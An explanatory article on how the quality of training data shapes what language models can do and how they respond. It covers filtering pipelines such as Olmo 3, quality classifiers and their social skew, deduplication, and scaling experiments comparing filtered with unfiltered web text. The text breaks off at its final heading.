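# How the quality of training data affects what language models can do and what they say

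## What do data quality, capability and appropriateness mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, based on the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use very large language models. Developers train these models on an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web. The collection includes encyclopedia articles and court rulings, but also spam, rumours, quarrels and incorrect homework answers. Both what a model can do and how it responds depend on the writing it was trained on.

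"Data quality" covers several properties of text that need not occur together, although people who build language models often speak of it as one property. The natural expectation that good text makes a good model and bad text a bad one also conflates two properties of the model. Capability is what the model can reliably do under suitable conditions, and appropriateness is whether its output suits the setting, audience and purpose. For example, a developer who removes every page containing an insult may also remove the only clear explanation of an obscure error message.

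### How a model learns from one sentence

Before a model can process the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. Common words usually stay whole and rarer ones are split, so this sentence might become The / capital / of / Australia / is / Can / berra / full stop, though the division differs between models. *Language Models*, a tutorial for newcomers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), describes the usual way to build the vocabulary of tokens, which is to start with single characters and repeatedly add the most frequent neighbouring pair as a new token until the vocabulary reaches its target size. The vocabulary therefore already reflects the training data, and words from a language that is scarce in that data end up split into many short pieces.

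Training then consists of next-token prediction. The model receives "The capital of Australia is" and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives 0.5 to "Can", 0.3 to "Sydney" and spreads the rest thinly over everything else. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes the loss, a measure of how surprising that token was to the model. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true continuation. With p = 0.5 it comes to 0.69; with p = 0.05 it would have been 3.0. If the model goes on to give "berra" 0.98 and the full stop 0.9, the losses are 0.02 and 0.11, and the average over the three tokens is about 0.27. For a text of n tokens the formula is

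L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

and lower is better. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. Here it is about 1.3, close to the minimum of 1 that a model would reach if it gave every true token a probability of 1.

After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. A large model has billions of parameters.

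This calculation doesn't check the text against facts about Australia. If a blog post says "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the same procedure raises the probability of "Sydney", and a model that had given "Can" a high probability there has a higher loss. A low loss means that the model is good at predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes.

Developers call the first and largest run of this procedure pretraining. For recent large models it covers trillions of tokens, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Developers measure the computation required in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Canada?", because pages with one quiz question tend to have another. That continuation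 is a reasonable prediction but useless to a user, and it doesn't show whether the model could have produced "Canberra" after a different opening.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it on instructions paired with the responses they want, on people's preferences between rival answers, or on tasks whose results a program can check. The model now answers the quiz question with "Canberra". In *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) write that pretraining supplies general knowledge and capabilities, while fine-tuning on instructions improves the model's ability to follow requests and brings its output closer to what people expect. Serrano and colleagues likewise regard post-training as a kind of customisation, and doubt that it builds "human values" into the model. Post-training differs from continued pretraining, in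 which developers take a finished model and run more next-token prediction on new text, such as a few years of medical journals.

### Five senses of "quality"

The technical literature uses the word "quality" loosely. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) points out that influential papers, including the one that introduced GPT-3, refer to "high-quality" text and give Wikipedia as an example without defining the term. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* says the term has no good definition for pretraining data and adopts a common usage, in which it means text that people are known to have written and that has probably been edited, such as books, patents and journal articles. This usage describes where text comes from but doesn't specify what the text should be good for.

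The quality of a text can mean several different things. The text may be correct, meaning that its statements are true or its code runs. It may be well written, meaning that it is clear, grammatical and well ordered. It may be informative, meaning that it teaches something many other pages don't. It may also be civil rather than toxic. Wang and colleagues cite a standard definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". They also report that developers usually filter for quality and toxicity in separate steps, so at least in practice they already treat the two as different problems.

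The fifth sense is usefulness for a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Unlike the other senses, it can't be judged from the document's text alone. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines a method in which a developer picks a reference set of good text and a classifier scores every web document by how likely it is to belong with that set. The top-scoring documents count as "higher-quality", and the developer judges the choice by how well the resulting model does on benchmarks. A different reference set or benchmark can change whether the same document counts as higher-quality.

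A document can be good in one of these senses and bad in another, as four invented examples show. The first is a polite, neatly laid out health page that advises readers to ask for antibiotics at the first sign of a cold, which is bad advice because colds are caused by viruses and antibiotics don't work on viruses. The second is a rude but correct reply on a programming forum to someone whose loop keeps skipping items: "ur deleting stuff from the list WHILE looping over it, genius. loop over a copy. god." The third is a cookie notice identical to the one on countless other sites. The fourth is an accurate first-aid leaflet, translated so clumsily that some sentences need reading twice.

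| Document | Correct | Well written | Informative | Civil | Useful for a programming benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite health page | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rude forum reply | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cookie notice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clumsy first-aid leaflet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of the cells are debatable. The health page, for example, makes many specific claims, and a reader who did not know the subject would call it informative. An automatic classifier can be misled in much the same way. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) warns that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its "educational" score.

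No ranking of the four documents holds for every purpose. Someone training a medical assistant would throw out the health page first, while someone training a programming assistant would want the forum reply, perhaps with the last word cut off. R. Wang and Strong made a similar point about data quality in 1996. As *Towards Trustable Language Models* (2024) summarises, they divided it into four categories: intrinsic quality, such as accuracy; contextual quality, such as relevance and completeness; representational quality, such as intelligibility; and accessibility. Contextual quality only makes sense relative to a use. Gururangan and colleagues take a similar view of training text and suggest that no simple, universal standard exists, since the best text may depend on what the model is for.

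Data quality is best taken to mean how well a body of text serves a stated training purpose. This definition is hard to apply when the purpose can't be stated precisely. A developer who trains a model for contract law can say fairly exactly what the text should be like, but the target for a general-purpose model is much vaguer, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* observes, and people fall back on proxies like resemblance to Wikipedia. Judgments of quality also depend on the stage of training at which the model is assessed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for judging pretraining text by the model that results after post-training, since few people now use a base model as it is. On that view, text that makes the base model behave worse might still be worth including.

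Some researchers still prefer a single number for quality because it can go into an equation with the size of the model and the amount of text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) defines a "data deficiency" Δ, which is never negative. In its simplest version, each piece of data is a clean value plus noise, ξᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, and quality is highest when every εᵢ is zero. By contrast, *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) rates text on eleven dimensions in four groups, covering language, knowledge, difficulty, and the correctness and completeness of information. A single noise term fits garbled or randomly corrupted text quite well, but it is much less clear what value of ε the forum reply should get.

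### What a model can do, and what suits the occasion

Developers and regulators often make claims about what a model "can" do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on the philosophy of human abilities to explain what these claims mean. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X just when it "would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they treat models as non-agents, so the notion of trying needs a technical stand-in. The word "would" means that a capability depends on what happens across a range of suitable conditions. A model can therefore have a capability and still fail on a particular attempt, just as a good batter can hit home runs and still miss the next pitch.

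Testing a capability requires a set of queries and a condition for success. For "can name capital cities", each country is a query, and the model succeeds when its output matches the atlas. The choice of queries limits what the test can show. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a man claims he can spot forged Ming vases. Testing him on vases from another dynasty is good evidence for his claim only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough. For the same reason, a capitals test that used only France, Italy and Japan would be weak evidence that a model can name the capitals of other countries.

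Capability is also a matter of degree. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) recommends measuring a failure rate over many cases instead of calling a model faulty for one mistake. A model that gets four of 190 capitals wrong fails about 2 per cent of the time, and few people would conclude that it can't name capitals.

Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as only the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat the tokenizer, the rule for picking a token from the scores, any hidden instructions from the company that runs the chatbot and any filter on its replies as background conditions. The reply a user sees therefore depends on both the model and these conditions, and either may contribute to a poor reply.

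No reference work can settle whether a response is appropriate. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes appropriateness as what guides people by prescribing and forbidding certain conduct, dress and speech, and stresses how much it shifts with context. A comedy-writing assistant can say things that a customer-service representative should not, and a writing assistant for a fantasy game has to be able to discuss some violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. Even the same person will hold a chatbot to different standards at different times. According to Serrano and colleagues, this variation makes social acceptability hard to turn into a task with a clear score.

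Civility is only part of it. Imagine that the beginner from the forum takes the question about the skipping loop to the help page of a software company, where a model answers. If a wrong answer comes back in a courteous and confident tone, the beginner loses an afternoon. The tone suits the help page but the answer defeats its purpose. A model that lacks the ability can still respond fittingly, by making its limits plain. The four combinations look like this:

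| | Fitting | Unfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Able | "When you remove an item, the later ones move up a place, so the loop steps over one. Loop over a copy of the list instead." | "You're deleting from the list while looping over it, genius. Use a copy and stop wasting people's time." |
| Unable | "I can't tell what is causing this. A colleague on the support desk can look at your code." | "Your computer is obviously broken. Buy a real one." |

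The columns describe whether an answer suits its setting. The same top-right answer would be appropriate if a scriptwriter requested it for a sitcom about a grumpy programmer. The rows describe the model, and sorting answers into them requires knowing what each model can do. A reader who sees only the output doesn't know this. The sneer about the broken computer could come from a model that doesn't understand loops, or from one that would explain the fault well if the text around the question looked less like a forum full of sneers.

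The top-right answer also closely resembles the rude forum reply, which raises the question of how poor text affects ability. Leaving the reply out of the training set removes a correct fix, and leaving the health page in adds a false belief, but a developer can't tell from either fact how much ability the finished model will gain or lose across a whole subject. There is also no reason to assume that a change in the training text moves ability and conduct in the same direction. A model trained on a great deal of abuse might become abusive, or it might become better at recognising abuse, and post-training might then change its manner without affecting its knowledge of programming.

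Evaluators still have to decide what a model's wrong answer is evidence of. Suppose a base model receives a quiz on which a pupil has answered the first nine questions wrongly, and the tenth asks for the capital of Australia. The model writes "Sydney". This is the wrong answer, but it is a rather good prediction of what the pupil would write next. An evaluator could count the error against the model's ability, its conduct, or the choice of test.

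## How do developers decide which text is good enough to train on?

Developers choose the web pages used to pretrain a base model, so they affect how many badly answered quizzes it is trained on. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of pages, so developers write programs that accept or reject each one. Companies often treat these choices as trade secrets, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) observe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. But the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models in 2025, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many pages most steps of the selection removed.

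### One page in the Olmo 3 pipeline

Suppose the forum thread about the skipping loop, with its rude but correct reply, is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo 3 team started from 104 of the archive's crawls, which were made between 2013 and the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents. Their first program, a text extractor, takes the page's HTML, discards the markup and as much of the menus and buttons as it can, and keeps the posts. When Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on the output of two extractors, the extractor that left less menu text behind produced the clearly better model.

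Developers then apply a series of fixed rules to the page and run two rounds of duplicate removal. The last column of the table comes from dividing the published counts.

| Step | What it removes | Share of the starting pool | Share of the pages that reach the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Known spam and adult sites | 0.9% | 1% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% | 41% |
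| Symbols | Pages with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% | 38% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves a lot | 12.5% | 34% |
| Line clean-up | Pages with almost nothing left once stock phrases and lines of numbers are gone | 2.8% | 12% |
| Language | Pages not in English | 2.4% | 11% |
| Sentences | Pages with few sentences or many suspicious ones | 3.7% | 19% |
| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 10.3% | 67% |
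| Near duplicates | Almost identical copies | 1.2% | 23% |

The order affects the numbers. A one-line page in Finnish counts as too short, so the language filter never sees it.

The forum thread probably passes, but only narrowly. If it consists of one question and one short reply, the length rule may remove it. A thread with more code than prose could fail the symbol rule, because code contains many brackets. The sentence rules reject a page if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least a fifth of them look suspicious, for example because they contain many capitalised words. The single "WHILE" in capitals should not get the thread rejected.

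These rules don't test whether the advice is correct, so the polite page that recommends antibiotics for a cold would pass them. But they are cheap to apply. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of this whole stage, which removed about 85 per cent of the documents, at roughly $11,300.

Simple filtering rules also discard good text. C4, an older and still widely used dataset, left out every page that contained a curly bracket, a character that many programming languages need, and every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues tested how each of C4's rules affected scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the sensible ending for a short passage. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule, but it deleted about 30 per cent of all tokens. The remaining rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and deleted only about 7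 per cent. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that a conventional set of rules removed 18 per cent of the tokens that a quality classifier had rated highly. When the researchers exempted highly rated pages from the rules, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 54.1 to 57.5, while the average on their other tests hardly changed.

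### Removing copies

Other sites may have copied the forum thread. The Olmo 3 team first computed a short numerical fingerprint from the full text of every page and kept only one page for each fingerprint. This cut the collection from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion.

Near copies, which might differ only in a header, need a measure of similarity. The program cuts each page into overlapping runs of five tokens. For two pages with sets of runs A and B, the similarity is

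J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs that both pages contain divided by the number that occur in at least one. Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion pages would take far too long. A method called MinHash therefore computes 26 groups of 11 small fingerprints per page, designed so that two pages agree on any one fingerprint with probability J. Two pages become candidates if they agree on a whole group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶. That is about 90 per cent for pages with J = 0.8 and about 1 per cent for pages with J = 0.5. The program then checks the candidates more closely and keeps the most recently crawled copy. A last pass deletes long passages that recur across pages, such as standard footers, and removes 14 per cent of the remaining text but hardly any whole pages.

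Removing copies can make a collection worse. Penedo and colleagues first went through their web crawls from newest to oldest, deleting whatever a newer crawl already contained. This left only a tenth of the text in one crawl from late 2013. They trained one model on that tenth and another on the text deleted from the same crawl, after removing the copies within it. The deleted text produced the better model, and the remaining tenth had more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online or get copied, so newer crawls contain them too, while the text missing from newer crawls is disproportionately junk. Deleting the older copies kept the good pages in the collection but made junk a larger share of it. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed copies only within each crawl.

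The Olmo 3 team removed copies across the whole collection, then deliberately repeated the best pages. One classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics and another gave each page a quality score. Within each topic, the team discarded the bottom 40 per cent and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The forum thread is therefore ranked against other pages about software, not encyclopedia articles about rivers. Ettinger and colleagues used small models to compare this approach with simply keeping a top slice, holding the training length fixed. On code, their approach reached a loss of 0.72 bits per byte, against 0.88 for the best simple cut. The final training data drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those the team started with.

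### How a quality classifier works

Since at least GPT-3, developers have filtered web text by comparing it with a reference set of text they consider good. They train a classifier, usually a small and fast one, to distinguish the reference text from a random sample of ordinary web text. The classifier then gives every page a quality score between 0 and 1, and the developers keep the top-scoring share of pages.

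Many people assume that this procedure finds the web pages most like the reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows why this isn't quite right. If the classifier is as good as it can be and has seen equal amounts of both kinds of text, the score is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of the page in the reference set and on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose that one kind of page is equally common in both, at 4 per thousand, and another makes up 2 per thousand of the reference set but only 0.2 per thousand of the web. The first kind is more typical of the reference set, yet it scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.91. A page does well by being unlike ordinary web text as well as by resembling the reference.

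In experiments with models of 350 million parameters, stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but did not reliably improve the models' predictions of the reference text. For most reference sets, the loss on that text fell at first and then rose as selection became stricter. For two of them, the strictest selections gave a higher loss than no filtering.

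*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* attributes this to the classifier filtering the reference set too. The researchers divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the selection became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which looked most like ordinary web text. The top tenth was also more similar to the benchmark questions. Filtering therefore moved the training data towards the part of the reference set that happened to be more useful for the benchmark.

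Filtered text could therefore be better for training than the reference text itself. Reference sets are usually too small to test this, so the researchers made a large one by using OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, to select the top 20 per cent of a web collection. They then filtered the web again with this new set as the reference and kept the top 1 per cent. A model trained on the twice-filtered text reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, against 50.1 per cent for a model trained on the large reference set. This is evidence that developers don't always need more text of the reference kind. But the large reference set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered web pages are better for training than a library of carefully edited books.

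Stricter filtering helps only up to a point. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) copied the GPT-3 filtering method, using a classifier to score documents by their resemblance to web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gao built six training sets, discarding between 41 and 93 per cent of documents. Each set held 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering did not mean less training text. As the filtering became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. On this explanation, the classifier's score is only a proxy for quality, and a very strict cut keeps pages that match the classifier's superficial features.

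To check this, Gao measured how much of each training set resembled books. If the score tracked quality in general, stricter filtering should have raised the share of book-like text. The share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60 per cent of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts declined earlier. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, and many of the 13 tasks showed no clear trend. The study is also old, and its turning point won't carry over to other classifiers. Still, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports a similar dip when the reference set consisted of mathematical web pages and the test covered general school science. Strict selection seems to work as long as the reference set and the test involve similar text.

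### Two definitions of a good page

Two public datasets from 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, show how much the selection depends on the definition of good text. To build FineWeb-Edu, developers had a language model rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings, because having a large model read every page would be too expensive. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert et al., 2026) proposes grouping similar pages instead of training a classifier. The large model rates a few pages from each group, and the method splits a group further only if its ratings are mixed.

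Without using ratings, DCLM-Baseline's classifier learned to recognise instructions paired with answers and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Olmo 3's classifier uses the same two sources and adds conversations with chatbots. Both classifiers favour pages that read like helpful answers. The forum thread may score better by this standard than by FineWeb-Edu's, where it is ranked against lesson notes, although its tone might lower its score under either standard.

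The two definitions overlap little. Su and colleagues applied both classifiers to one crawl, and at least one classifier rated 11.4 million documents highly. The classifiers agreed on only 10 per cent of these. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone picked 35 per cent, and DCLM's alone picked 54 per cent.

Models with 8 billion parameters, each trained for a trillion tokens on one of the two published datasets, scored 53.4 on MMLU with DCLM and 42.9 with FineWeb-Edu. The datasets also differ in size and text extraction, so this gap can't be attributed to the quality filters alone. FineWeb-Edu contains about 0.2 trillion tokens of distinct text, against 1 trillion for DCLM. When Su and colleagues used each classifier to select text from the same 13 crawls, the MMLU scores were 56.0 for DCLM and 55.4 for FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was ahead on school science and DCLM's on HellaSwag. Two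 filters that agree on few documents can therefore produce models of similar overall ability, which makes it doubtful that either one identifies the good part of the web. Su and colleagues combined several classifiers and accepted a page if any one of them rated it highly. This more than doubled the amount of highly rated text, with no loss in the average score. They also had a model rewrite poor pages instead of discarding them.

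### Whose writing scores well

The text in a reference set comes from particular people, and a classifier trained on it may give higher scores to text written in a similar way. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with articles from American high-school newspapers. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter, with books, Wikipedia and popular news and web articles as the reference, and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. They then used each school's postcode to compare the scores with census data.

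Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect is small when the others are held constant. A rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population, or a doubling of local house prices, adds one point to a school's average score on a scale of 100. Combined, the published coefficients imply a gap of about 12 points between a school in a wholly urban county and one in a wholly rural county, if the urban school has four times as many pupils, its area has house prices four times as high, and 60 per cent of adults there have degrees, against 20 per cent in the rural school's area. All the social factors together explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

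The subject of an article made a larger difference. Among opinion pieces, an article wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. This suggests one way the social skew could arise, since a pupil's first-person account of a local event is less like national news than an essay about an election. Olmo 3 ranks pages within topics, which should reduce the effect of subject but not of style.

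Gururangan and colleagues found little agreement between the filter's scores and other judgments of quality, including accuracy and literary merit. This weakens the argument that the filter rewards good writing, which better-funded schools teach more successfully. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received about the same scores. The scores of essays from an English-language exam correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

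The study did not measure dialect directly, but it cites Dodge and colleagues (2021), who found that lists of banned words remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups. Such lists are a kind of toxicity filter, which raises separate problems. The school results also come from only one filter, and a filter that uses chatbot conversations and simple explanations as its reference set may favour different writers.

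### Judging a filter by its results

Developers can reasonably reply that a filter is a tool for building a better model, so if the model is better, it matters little whether the filter matches anyone's idea of good prose. Penedo and colleagues applied this principle. For each design choice, they trained small models that differed only in their data and compared them on eight benchmarks. They trained two models for each version of the data to reduce the influence of chance, and more than 70 in all. Such testing is much better than relying on intuition, which had led them to expect, wrongly, that removing more copies would help.

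However, this reply depends on how developers measure whether a model is better. The eight benchmarks test school science, exam knowledge and common sense in English. If a filter removed most of the poetry, or most of the writing from rural areas, these scores might not change. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* concludes that classifier filtering is best seen as a way of bringing the training data closer to the evaluations. The paper starts from the premise that if one text is cleaner than another, training on it should also help a model predict the dirtier text. This largely held when text was made dirtier by shuffling its words, but not when the classifier's ranking determined which text counted as cleaner.

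The choice of data also depends on what developers want the model to do well. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the mixture of sources and topics for code and for general questions, and each mixture gave the lowest loss on the task it was tuned for. No mixture was best at both, so they settled on a sensible compromise, but benchmark results can't determine how much a developer should care about each subject.

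The reply has some force against the finding about school newspapers, because Gururangan and colleagues trained no language model on the filtered text. They showed that the filter's selections are skewed, but not that a model trained on them serves anyone worse. Testing that would require comparing two models that differ only in the filter, using the language of the people it tends to leave out. The usual benchmarks don't test this, so good results on them don't answer the complaint.

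Results from small models may also mislead developers planning a large one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the unfiltered collection gave a lower loss than the filtered ones once the model and the training run were both large enough.

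## Does better text make a more capable model?

Two results from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In one experiment, researchers combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training sets from the same years, and found that newer data saved far more computation than newer designs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that large enough models did best with unfiltered data. The results conflict mostly because the models in the first experiment had plenty of text for a short training run, while those in the second had little text for a long one.

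### What a twelvefold gain means

In the first experiment, researchers picked one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger web collection with a far more elaborate filter. The researchers then trained models from scratch using the combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model.

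A common approximation for training compute in FLOP is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. With the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 5.8 billion tokens.

Loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever collection most resembled that text, so the researchers compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They converted the scores into compute multipliers by dividing 10¹⁹ FLOP by the smallest amount of compute at which the new collection matched the old collection's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The change from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0, so the new text needed only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the old. The change in model recipe gave a multiplier of 3.7. These multipliers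 measure the reduction in compute needed for the same score, so a multiplier of 12 doesn't mean that the model is twelve times as capable or that its score rises twelvefold.

The two gains don't simply multiply. If they did, the 2025 recipe and data together would give about a 44-fold gain over the 2019 pair. The researchers estimate the joint gain at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. They also describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in scores across their grid. But they trained each combination only once, and effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in computation.

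Epoch AI had already suggested, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that better data might explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. The crossed experiment supports this for small models, with reservations. "Data" here covers everything that changed between the collections, including their size, the text extraction and the removal of copies, so a quality filter alone did not produce the twelvefold gain. The measured gain also depends heavily on the tests used. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that legal opinions and patents do little for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different multipliers.

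Experiments on small models may also overstate the value of clean data. The researchers acknowledge this, reasoning that a large model has room to absorb much more bad data than a small one. They add that many changes in model design made very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't show up in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Training on everything

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* takes its title from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods which use more computation tend to overtake methods built on human judgment. For the paper, three Stanford University researchers drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The last column of the table shows the published shares multiplied by the size of the pool.

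| Training set | What the filter keeps | Share of the pool | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | Everything | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages that don't repeat themselves too much | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
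| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages without copies and with high classifier scores | 2.1% | 14 million |

The Stanford researchers wanted to know the lowest loss that each set allows if computation is no object:

L*(D) = min ℓ(D, M, N), over all M and N,

where D is the training set, M the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. They approximated this minimum by training models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for many different lengths of time. Most runs passed over the same text repeatedly. The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbook-like writing, and averaged the three. All of these are much cleaner than the raw pool, so the comparison doesn't reward a model merely for predicting junk.

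With the smallest model, the unfiltered pool still did worse than the first four filtered sets after 100 billion tokens of training, with no sign that it would catch up. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the pool eventually beat all five filtered sets, and it did so earlier as the models grew. The pool went from worst of the six sets with little computation to best with the most, where a 1-billion-parameter model trained on it reached a loss of 3.37. Scores on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier.

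DCLM-Baseline had only 14 million tokens, very little for a model with a billion parameters, which could explain why it did worse than the pool. But a version with 100 million tokens from the same filter also did worse once the model and the training run were large enough. This makes the result harder to dismiss as an accident of one tiny dataset, although 100 million tokens is still less than a sixth of the pool.

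### Adding junk on purpose

The researchers also made the pool worse. In one set of runs, they added documents made of random strings, drawn from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters. In another, they added real web documents that weren't already in the pool, with the words in random order. In the most extreme case, these outnumbered the original text eight to one.

Both kinds of junk hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the gap closed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, every set with shuffled documents except the most extreme one overtook the clean pool after about 11 billion tokens of training. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from a scrambled "The capital of France is Paris" that "France" and "Paris" are connected.

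The random strings contain no such information, and they mostly had almost no effect on large models. A small dose, 20 per cent of the pool, improved the result slightly. The researchers suggest that the strings may make the model less likely to memorise the pool, or may resemble real text a little in word length and spacing.

The model trained with shuffled documents lost its advantage on the first token of a document. At that point a model cannot tell whether the text will be shuffled or ordinary, so training on shuffled text distorts its prediction. The researchers consider this unimportant in practice, since few people use a language model for a single token, but it shows that a model's tolerance of junk depends on whether it can recognise the junk.

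### How far away is the crossing point?

The results so far come from a pool about 360,000 times smaller than the full collection. To test the effect of pool size, the researchers compared the unfiltered text with RefinedWeb alone on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text gave better results after roughly one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a 2-billion-token pool and ten over a 10-billion-token pool. A 15-fold increase in pool size therefore raised the training needed about 150-fold, from about 0.7 billion tokens to 100 billion.

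Larger models need fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model showed no crossing on the largest pool, so more training can't always make up for a small model.

The researchers extrapolated in two ways. One assumes 600 training tokens for every parameter, a ratio they take from the DeepSeek V4 model, and the other assumes four passes over the data. Both predict that the full 240-trillion-token pool will overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest known pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and

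10³⁰ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2,000,

so the crossing requires about 2,000 times as much computation. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest runs by 2030, which would still be ten times too little.

By C = 6ND, 10³⁰ FLOP at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 10 quadrillion tokens, or roughly 40 passes over the pool. With only four passes, using the same compute would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters, so the two methods give the same total but imply very different models.

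That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods start from the same measured crossing points. The crossing on the 10-billion-token pool took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the projection extends more than a billionfold beyond it. The measurements fit straight lines closely (R² above 0.99), but the trend could bend beyond the measured range. The projection may also be off because the whole archive contains many duplicate pages, while a tiny random sample contains few. The researchers don't expect duplication to change their general conclusion, but their experiments barely test its effect.

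*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to remove duplicates. Removing exact copies left 83 per cent of the text and, according to the paper's fitted curves, cut the computation needed to reach a given loss about a hundredfold. That estimate relies on extending the curves far beyond the paper's largest models, so its size deserves the same suspicion as the 10³⁰ figure. Still, a developer could accept the case for keeping badly written pages and still delete duplicates.

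### Why a large model can tolerate junk

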